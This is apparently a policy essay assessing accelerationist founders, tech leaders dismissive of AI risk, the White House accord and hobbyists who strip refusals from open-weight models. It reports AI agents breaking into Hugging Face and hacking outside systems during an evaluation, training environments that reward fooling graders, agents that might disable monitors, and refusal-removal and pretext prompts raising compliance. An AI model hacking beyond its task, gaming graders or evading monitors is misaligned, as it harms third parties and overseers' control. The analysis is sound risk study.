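Andreessen's energy target is hard to take literally. He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then a thousand times more. At about 10 kilowatts each, eight billion people would use 80 terawatts. A thousand times that is about two-thirds of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 30°C. Settling other planets, which he also expects, would postpone the problem. Tushnet quotes Adam Becker's calculation in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* that if energy use keeps growing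 at today's rate, we would need the output of every star in the observable universe within 3,700 years.

### Deaths from delay

Andreessen writes that any slowdown of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes the same case more carefully. It argues that people can reliably predict only short-term consequences, so they should be very reluctant to impose definite harms on the living for speculative benefits that might take billions of years to arrive.

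The number of lives at stake is large. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths and a pause postponed that by a year. The pause would cost 30 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8 billion, so the pause would save lives on balance if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than

$$\frac{30\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion}} = 0.375\%$$

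This calculation ignores everyone not yet born, so rejecting longtermism doesn't refute it. A pause is justified only if it would reduce the risk by that much, and a long pause might not if only careful firms observed it. A two-week delay, like OpenAI's after the Hugging Face incident, would need to reduce the risk by only about one in 7,000.

A pause might also reduce growth less than accelerationists think. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares stopping AI to halting technology itself, on the grounds that AI would be the source of nearly all growth. A commenter replies that even if AI's basic intelligence stayed at 2027 levels, growth would rise well above 5% a year as people adapted existing AI to robotics and other uses.

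### Regulation and concentrated power

Verdon and bayeslord argue that regulators see only part of a complex economy and rely on crude models of it, and that a hierarchy is vulnerable to corruption at the top. Competition lets people try many approaches at once. They cite their version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that a population's average fitness changes faster when fitness varies more. A licensing authority would reduce this variety and might serve the largest firms. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because incumbents do sometimes help write the rules for their own industry.

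Natural selection works by eliminating failures, but only if the rest of the population survives them. If one developer's mistake could kill everyone, more variety among developers is dangerous, because the least careful one can act alone (the unilateralist's curse).

Removing regulation may not spread power out, either. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that very fast growth lets whoever is slightly ahead take over. If one developer has a three-month lead and capability doubles every two years, its AI is 9% more capable than its nearest rival's. The AI is twice as capable if doubling takes three months, and about 90 times as capable if it takes two weeks. Developing AI as fast as possible could therefore produce the concentration of power that accelerationists fear.

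### Unproven doom

Andreessen says a long campaign to demoralise society has gone by several names, including "existential risk". Verdon and bayeslord say people needn't worry about intelligent machines that lack consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. That gives him a reason to dislike the outcome but doesn't make it less likely.

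Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more persuasive sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people adopt inventions more slowly than researchers produce them. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. If they are right, society will have time to notice and correct many mistakes. But they take accidents and misuse seriously and argue for different precautions, so their argument doesn't support a founder who wants no precautions at all.

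People often take precautions against unproven dangers, so the lack of proof that AI will cause a catastrophe is not enough reason to reject safety constraints. A participant in the discussion of *The technology bucket error* points out that a person can expect AI to go well and still find a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high. The Hugging Face incident provides little evidence about extinction, but it makes it hard for sceptics to dismiss an unwanted attack by AI as speculation.

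### Buterin's defensive alternative

Buterin agrees with accelerationists that technology is amazing and that delaying it does great harm, but he argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that AI differs fundamentally from other technologies and deserves unique care. Unchained reports that he objects to both accelerationists and their opponents having too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies, such as secure software and better defences against pandemics, that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority.

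The main difficulty is that many tools help attackers as well as defenders. As Epoch's Firefox exploits showed, even a published security fix can help an attacker who acts before users install it. Defensive work may also take longer than dangerous work.

Buterin has since proposed stronger measures. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) describes his proposal to make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable and, only if liability proved too weak, to impose a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%. Under this plan, large AI chips would need regular authorisation from several international bodies, which could not exempt a favoured company.

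Buterin and Verdon debated in March 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summarises Verdon's e/acc as the view that we should go faster because progress is the only path forward, and Buterin's d/acc as the view that we must accelerate carefully or risk losing control. By that description, Verdon's position has changed little since 2022. A founder who accepts d/acc has accepted that some AI development should wait.

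### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), is its most eminent defender. He presented the case in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and gave it in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

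- Humanity has no single authority or agreed view about how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession by AI is inevitable and suggests that people could regard the AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He has also said that change should be voluntary.

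Each step of the argument is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong. Countries have restrained biological weapons and human cloning, though imperfectly, without a world government. Intelligence is also a poor predictor of who holds power among humans. Even if succession were certain in the long run, people could still influence when it happened and on what terms, and they could still object to being killed by their successors.

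Others have held similar views. The roboticist Hans Moravec described robots in 1988 as humanity's "mind children", and Elon Musk says Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with people. The philosopher Nick Land, whose writing inspired parts of e/acc, went further. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile account based on an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, says Land sees capitalism as a means to human extinction and artificial superintelligence. Lê thinks Land's ideas differ radically from most accelerationism today.

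Effective accelerationists disagree about humanity's future. Verdon and bayeslord say e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that intelligence must move to other substrates to spread to the stars. This could mean people choosing to become machines or machines replacing people who never agreed to it. Andreessen clearly rejects replacement, saying that the machines work for us and that he wants at least 50 billion people. Critics often miss this difference. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, attributes the hope for a "worthy successor" to a broad belief system that includes effective altruism, although effective altruists are among e/acc's main opponents.

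The difference matters because it determines whether evidence can change a founder's mind. Suppose a project will either bring a benefit $B$ or, with probability $p$, lead to human replacement, which the founder counts as a loss $L$. He goes ahead if

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If $B$ is 1 and $L$ is 19, he accepts a risk of up to 5%. A founder who believes the risk is 1% will go ahead, but he should stop if tests persuade him that it is 10%. For a successionist, $L$ may be zero, and then he goes ahead at any risk short of certainty. If he prefers replacement, he goes ahead even at a risk of 100%.

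A founder who underestimates the risk may only be careless, but a committed successionist understands it, so only outside limits on what he can build are likely to work. Most successionists are probably less extreme. One who wants the successors to be conscious or kind has a reason to test for those qualities and might accept a delay to get them right. Unlike some other groups, successionists don't usually want anyone killed.

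### What accelerationists control

None of the best-known accelerationist organisations trains frontier models. Some of the people below avoid the e/acc label, and some of Leading the Future's donors have ordinary commercial reasons to give.

| Organisation | What it controls | Main influence on dangerous capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extropic | Experimental, energy-saving chips | Might make AI much cheaper to run |
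| Mechanize | Environments in which other companies train AI | Improves its customers' frontier models |
| tiny corp | Software and computers for running AI locally | Widens access to open-weight models |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Venture funds and stakes in several developers | Finances developers and lobbies governments |
| Leading the Future | Election spending | Helps to decide who writes AI laws |

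Extropic has claimed that its chips could use about 10,000 times less energy than ordinary ones, but the figure comes from simulations of small image-generating models. There is little reason so far to expect the same savings for language models, though if they did occur, many more actors could afford to run powerful ones.

Mechanize is closest to the frontier. Former Epoch AI researchers founded it in 2025, aiming to eventually automate all work. According to an announcement in the show notes for Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, its customers include the top AI labs and it has contributed to recent gains in coding ability. Its work could also affect safety, because if one of its training environments rewards a model for fooling the grader, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. But the customer decides whether to use the environment and tests the finished model.

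Accelerationists get more of their influence from money than from technology. Andreessen's firm, a16z, announced more than $15 billion of new funds in January 2026, which would pay for many training runs the size of GPT-5's. The firm would still need experienced researchers and access to chips, but it has backed teams that have both. In 2025 it led a $2 billion funding round for Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff. An accelerationist with a strong team could therefore probably get frontier-scale funding within months.

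Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums. It launched in August 2025 with backing from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Spending does not guarantee results. a16z had supported a moratorium on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. Anthropic has since given $20 million to an opposing group.

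Accelerationist ideas may also reach governments informally. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* argues that e/acc was an important part of the thinking behind Elon Musk's campaign to cut the American federal bureaucracy. It also says the campaign had many overlapping causes, so the post is weak evidence of how much the ideology mattered.

### Does the ideology change safety practice?

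There is little evidence that money from accelerationist investors makes AI companies less careful. Companies backed by a16z, one such investor, evidently take very different approaches to safety. It has invested in OpenAI, which ranks near the top of the Future of Life Institute's index, in xAI and Mistral, which rank near the bottom, and in Safe Superintelligence, which says safety is its central purpose. This comparison can't rule out a moderate effect, since nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved with other investors.

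Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that e/acc and effective altruism are both thin philosophical cover for the technology industry's old impulses. If so, an accelerationist founder would behave much the same without the philosophy. This is hard to test when speed is also profitable, so cases where caution is profitable are more informative. Mechanize is a small example. The announcement that described its customers also advertised a $500,000 job for an engineer to build tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that a model's developers do not want). The company offered $300,000 to people who would write puzzles that models can't yet solve. Customers who want safer models can apparently get safety work from a company whose founders favour acceleration.

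This judgement would be weaker if a founder cancelled an affordable safety test that customers wanted, or published a model's weights after a bad result, and gave accelerationist reasons for doing so. Several such cases would show that it understates how much the ideology matters.

### Telling a slogan from a commitment

Many people have used accelerationist language because it was fashionable or because it annoyed their opponents. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, and several other prominent figures put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. That takes almost no effort or sacrifice, so it is weak evidence about how anyone would handle a dangerous model.

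Suppose that a fifth of founders are careless or reckless, and that 60% of them use the label, compared with 30% of other founders. If a founder uses the label, the probability that he is careless or reckless rises from 20% to 33%. Now suppose that half of the careless or reckless founders would release a model despite a bad safety test, compared with 5% of the others. If a founder does that, the probability rises from 20% to 71%. These proportions are invented, but an action that careful founders rarely take is stronger evidence of carelessness than a label that many of them use.

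An assessor can look for such actions in four places:

- **Hiring.** A founder who rejects safety on principle will leave safety posts empty even when he can afford to fill them. An advertisement like Mechanize's is a modest sign of the opposite, and would count for more if the person hired could block a product.
- **Testing.** Since some basic tests are cheap, a well-funded developer that skips even those has probably chosen to.
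- **Release decisions.** A delay after a worrying result is strong evidence of care, especially if a rival is about to release something similar.
- **Positions on bills.** Opposing a licensing system is compatible with taking safety seriously. Opposing incident reporting, whistleblower protection and testing as well is much harder to explain that way.

Leading the Future says it wants one national framework in place of different state laws. It may sincerely prefer simpler rules, or it may want almost none. The easiest way to find out is to ask which specific duties it would put in a federal law, then see whether it spends money on candidates who support them.

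## Large technology firms whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk

Meta and Nvidia already have the money to train a frontier model, which most accelerationist founders would have to raise. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about a thousand times the estimated rental cost of GPT-5's final training run. The heads of both companies have played down the danger of an AI catastrophe. If that makes a firm less careful, it matters most at these companies, because they can reach any AI capability that exists. But xAI has a failing grade on the AI Safety Index even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns of extinction.

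### What the leaders say

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2017 that people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI were "pretty irresponsible". But in a July 2025 essay he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. "Dismisses" is too strong for his present view, though he still thinks companies can manage the danger by themselves.

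Mark Zuckerberg gave his reasons for rejecting an industry slowdown in a post on 15 September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for one. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) summarises his argument that users will not want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for harm, so each laboratory already has good reason to slow down when safety requires it. He also suggested that laboratories put most of their computing power into products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. He said Meta had committed to this.

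Zuckerberg's argument works best when the user would also be the victim. But a fraudster wants an agent that follows instructions faithfully, and such an agent is well aligned in Zuckerberg's sense.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, is much more dismissive, although his statements vary:

- In July 2026 he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense".
- In August he said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out.
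- In early September he told a G20 event that governments should regulate actual harm instead of hypothetical harm, and compared AI to cars, which became safer as they developed.
- Later that month he told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and called other AI leaders irresponsible for suggesting otherwise.

Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, collects most of these remarks. The last is narrower than it sounds, because somebody could agree about 2030 and still worry about 2035. It is also no better supported than the opposite view. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and nobody can measure which of them is closer to the truth. The comparison with cars can also support the case for regulation, since American cars became far safer partly because Congress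 passed a safety law in 1966 and regulators then required seat belts in new cars.

Huang also suspects the motives of people who want a slowdown. According to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, he thinks they are asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He is partly right, since an agreement among competitors to slow down may break antitrust law and might need an exemption. But that exemption would not excuse anyone from paying for harm their AI caused.

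Yann LeCun has given the most technical reasons for doubting catastrophic risk. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a startup that builds models of how the physical world behaves. He called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023 and "complete B.S." in 2024. In November 2025, when Anthropic reported that state hackers had automated an attack with Claude, he told a worried US senator that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating him.

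Yann LeCun has not changed his mind since leaving Meta. In September 2026, Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* listed him among the researchers who doubt that current neural networks show that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports his view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

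### Have recent results answered LeCun?

One of LeCun's arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability $e$ of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens stays right with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance, so long tasks should almost always fail.

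The argument's weak point is its assumption that mistakes accumulate "irrecoverably". An agent that writes faulty code can run it, see it fail and try again. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance, some for less than $50 a run. That would be very hard to explain if mistakes could not be corrected along the way.

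LeCun may still be right that language models lack something that human-level intelligence requires, such as a good understanding of the physical world. Anthropic has told the US government that it expects systems at least as good as top human experts as early as late 2026 or early 2027, so his claim may soon get a clearer test. But a model doesn't need to match people at everything to be dangerous. Mythos can break into computers even if it understands the physical world poorly.

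He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build in limits. The first claim seems right, but it is less reassuring than it was, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on an evaluation and needed no desire for power.

### Meta's conduct

LeCun led research and did not decide what Meta released, so Zuckerberg's decisions are better evidence of how careful the company is. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* records the company's first safety framework, from February 2025, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk.

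In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control as a third kind of catastrophe. Meta now also publishes safety reports on its main models. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares the model with Meta's risk thresholds and describes how Meta decided to release it and how it protects the weights. A similar report followed for Muse Spark 1.1. However, Meta is also one of the four companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so although its rules cover more dangers, it now promises less about what it will do if it finds one.

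Meta also kept Muse Spark's weights private, after years of publishing the weights of its Llama models. *Life After Llama* says Meta did this mainly to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Whatever the reason, Meta can still correct or withdraw a model whose weights it has kept private.

Zuckerberg's best evidence is that Meta delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". Under the previous section's test, a delay after a worrying result is strong evidence of care. But Zuckerberg has not said what Meta found, and companies also delay models that perform badly. Meta was behind its rivals at the time, so the delay hurt it less than it would have hurt a company in the lead. The delay would be much better evidence if Meta published the test result that caused it and what changed before release.

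Meta's treatment of critics is evidence on the other side. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and through "other suppression of dissent". In March 2025 Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir. Her book is mostly not about AI, but an engineer who found a dangerous flaw in Muse would know about the case and might be less willing to speak up.

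### Nvidia's conduct

Nvidia publishes open-weight models, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as one of twelve developers with a published safety policy. Even so, one of its models had the worst published result on Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions.

Despite Huang's comments about extinction, Nvidia invests in safety where there is a market. On 28 September 2026 it announced a platform for controlling agents. One part, OpenShell, isolates an agent and restricts its access to files, networks and passwords. Another, Sentry, runs on separate processors and can quarantine an agent that tries to exceed its limits. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if laboratories had used it early enough. Nobody can check that claim, and Nvidia has a product to sell, but separate processors are a sensible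 place to put a monitor that an agent might try to disable.

Nvidia's larger influence comes from its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both use its technology. Nvidia has invested in both companies, which have the two highest scores on the Institute's index, and in xAI and Mistral, which have failing grades. It is also buying Hugging Face. Hong notes that developing AI at full speed sells more chips, and that more security against rogue agents would too. A fall in demand would hurt Nvidia far more than one customer's carelessness would.

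This position also gives Nvidia an unusual chance to do good. A developer that adopts a burdensome precaution alone may fall behind its rivals. If Nvidia required the same precaution of every large buyer, none would fall behind the others by adopting it. Google and AMD make competing chips, so Nvidia could not demand much, but it could probably demand basic monitoring of agents. Doing so would be good evidence that Huang's scepticism about extinction matters little in practice.

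### xAI, where the leader warns of extinction

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He incorporated xAI the same month. He has since put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at about 20%. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Musk replied, "Dario is right".

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It published one in August, about six weeks after releasing Grok 4. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds non-binding in effect.

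A former engineer says xAI fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety. He sued in June 2026 (iTech Post, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired*, 2026) and later testified to the New York City Council (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026). These are one man's allegations, though they are consistent with the Institute's report that it did not find a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Grok's public failures are better documented. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, after another change, it praised Hitler. At the end of December, xAI expanded Grok's image editing, and users of the social network X began asking it to undress people in photographs.

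The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, around 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had produced three annual risk reports under the Act without assessing Grok. In one of those reports, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

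Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Playtech's *Companiile lui Elon Musk, date în judecată* reports Virginia's claim that the companies loosened Grok's restrictions to attract users and revenue. The companies reply that users deliberately broke the rules, and that they strengthened the safeguards after discovering the abuse. No court has decided who is liable. If Virginia is right, xAI was reckless. By the companies' own account, it was at least careless, because a few hours of testing for obvious misuse would probably have exposed the problem.

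Three times, xAI changed a product that millions of people were using without first catching an obvious failure. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a company with that habit could do the same with a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

### Does belief predict the grade?

The table sets leaders' stated views beside their companies' scores in the July 2026 index.

| Company | Leaders' stated view of catastrophic risk | Overall score |
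| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amodei: a 10 to 25% risk, and development should slow | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Altman: grave in the worst case, and development should slow | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: serious enough that he would support a pause | 2.01 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: each company can manage it | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Unclear | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unclear | 0.87 |
| xAI | Musk: extinction is a real danger | 0.65 |
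| DeepSeek | Unclear | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Leaders play it down and sometimes dismiss it | 0.33 |

The four companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe score 1.9 on average, and the two whose leaders play it down score 0.8. This difference could be due to chance, since the two sceptics would do this badly 2 times in 15 if the six companies' scores were shuffled at random. If Zuckerberg were classed as "unclear", Mistral would be the only company left in the sceptical group.

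Finding out what the other three leaders think would not help much. Even if we could quantify all nine leaders' beliefs and found a correlation of 0.5 with their companies' scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be strong or slightly negative.

Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because the index gives companies some credit for leaders who acknowledge the danger, and people who worry about AI may choose to work at companies that were already careful. Mistral also disputes the index's low scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the company as saying that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build their own controls, and that letting a few companies decide what is safe behind closed doors is itself a risk. That is a fair point about safeguards,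 but it doesn't explain why Mistral published no dangerous-capability tests.

A leader who warns of catastrophe can still ignore a particular warning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from 29 September that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings described the danger that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was reckless, not just careless, and Altman's beliefs about catastrophic risk would not have made the company any safer when it received the warnings.

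On this evidence, a leader's dismissal of catastrophic risk is a modest reason for concern. It probably matters most for precautions against dangers that have not yet occurred, because even a sceptic has reason to prevent familiar harms, which can lead to scandals and lawsuits.

### What restrains large firms anyway

Liability restrains a rich company more than a startup, but even Nvidia, worth about $5 trillion in September 2026, could not pay for the worst disasters. At an assumed $10 million per death, its entire value would cover at most 500,000 deaths. Legal action is also slow. Oregon and Virginia sued almost eleven months after the surge of Grok images.

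Customers mainly demand protection for themselves, and some may want less protection for others. If Virginia's claim is right, some of Grok's users wanted weaker safeguards, and xAI expected to profit by providing them.

Staff can refuse to work on a project, or leave and speak publicly, as the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. Skilled researchers are scarce, so losing them hurts a firm. But worried researchers probably avoid firms whose leaders mock their worries, which leaves fewer people there to object. Nearly 600 Anthropic employees are thought to have made over $100 million each from its stock-market debut in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). Such wealth makes it easier to resign, but employees who still hold shares have a reason to keep quiet.

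Companies that list their shares must tell investors about risks, but investors may not mind. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects shareholders to make caution harder. Outside shareholders could do little to make Meta more or less cautious, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

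Governments can act much faster than courts or shareholders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, and it later imposed similar restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an order works even if the company's leaders dismiss the risk, but whether the government issues one depends on its own view of the risk, and President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His administration has also pressed the EU to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly, which could weaken the investigation into Grok.

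### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk signed it in person. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

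The accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

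The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. None of its four layers requires a company to delay a release or publish its auditor's findings.

The companies agreed on dates later, at a meeting on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date.

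Letting each company choose its auditor is a serious weakness. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues studied polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions as just below the legal limit although the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became more truthful and the factories polluted less. The White House could copy most of this cheaply by assigning auditors itself.

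### Which restraints would survive a race?

If Meta's auditor reported a serious flaw in the next Muse just as a rival was about to release a better model, the accord would probably not stop Meta from releasing Muse anyway. Breaking the accord carries no penalty, and Meta's leaders could say that fixing the flaw after release still counted as remedying it. Customers would probably object only if the flaw endangered them. Some staff might object, but Meta's record with critics gives them reason to hesitate.

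Liability would be more effective, since an auditor's written warning would be powerful evidence in court. This may be the accord's most useful effect. An executive who has read the warning cannot claim to have missed the danger, so ignoring it is reckless rather than merely careless, and a jury may punish the company more heavily. The threat of liability might also tempt companies to choose auditors who write very little down.

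Firms would be most likely to obey a binding order that applied to every developer, because obeying it would not put one firm behind the others. Several states now require incident reports, and Illinois requires audits. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles. Until such a law passes, these firms will be about as careful as their leaders choose to be with any danger that has not yet cost them money.

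The first reports under the accord should test this judgement. If Meta or xAI delays an important release because of an auditor's finding while a competitor goes ahead, voluntary restraints are stronger than they appear here. If Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model over an auditor's objection, leaders' fear of catastrophe protects the public even less than the index suggests.

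## Hobbyists who remove safeguards from open-weight models

Auditors and board committees can't restrain somebody who alters a downloaded model at home. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has changed so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can make this change cheaply, and many of the people who do are hobbyists. They can't build a frontier model, but they can remove some of the safeguards from somebody else's model and publish the result for strangers to use.

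### How many there are

Most known uncensored models are on Hugging Face, where each upload has its own page, called a repository. Published counts differ widely:

- Over 6,000 models carried the label of one particular removal method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).
- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories in September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may never have lost any safeguards.
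- Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found over 11,000 by tracing links between models and harmful training data. Their definition is broad enough to include Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had no safety training to remove.
- 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026.
- Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, counted over 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards in late September 2026, as CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports.

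Copies and false hits probably explain much of the gap. The search by 10a Labs returned 17,727 repositories, and an AI classifier rejected 30% as irrelevant. Of the 12,360 left, only 3,471 were newly altered models. Another 8,164 were copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were harmful datasets or mergers of several models.

So about one search hit in five was a distinct altered model. If the same proportion holds for Tech Against Terrorism's 29,000 hits, there are about 5,700 altered models. By early 2026 people were publishing about 338 newly altered models a month, up from 89 before somebody automated the work in late 2025. As a second rough estimate, another six and a half months at the early 2026 rate would also bring the total to about 5,700. Both estimates depend on a classifier that 10a Labs did not check against human judgement.

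Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across all 8,608 repositories, while a single popular model from Alibaba had 38.4 million. Downloads don't equal users, because one person may download the same model repeatedly, but these figures suggest that uncensored models are a small part of open-weight use.

Most of these models are also small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, and 41% of the repositories in 10a Labs' data have models with between 3 and 8 billion. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model is about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop.

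### What altered models hand over

Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. It scored each model out of 100 on how consistently it refused, giving more weight to more serious subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Three in five failed. Open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones overall, but every model altered with one common method for removing refusals failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 in its altered version.

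The pass rule is strict, since a model fails if it answers even one mass-casualty request. A model that answers one such request in 200 on average would fail a 200-request test 63% of the time, so the overall failure rate may include many models that almost always refuse. But the fall from 97 to 3 is much too large for the strict rule to explain.

Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that the test measures only what a model will provide, not whether anyone could use the answer successfully. A fluent, specific answer could therefore count against a model even if it would not work. Tech Against Terrorism reported no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

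*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes an earlier pilot that helps show how much difference the refusals made. Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley runs, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Two altered models in the sample complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

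On these figures, an altered model helps an openly malicious user five or six times as often as a typical model does, but only a little over twice as often when the user is prepared to lie. The comparison is loose, since the averages cover many different models. Even so, refusals seem to be a fairly weak barrier to a patient liar, and they probably do more against impulsive people who say what they want.

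### Why people make them

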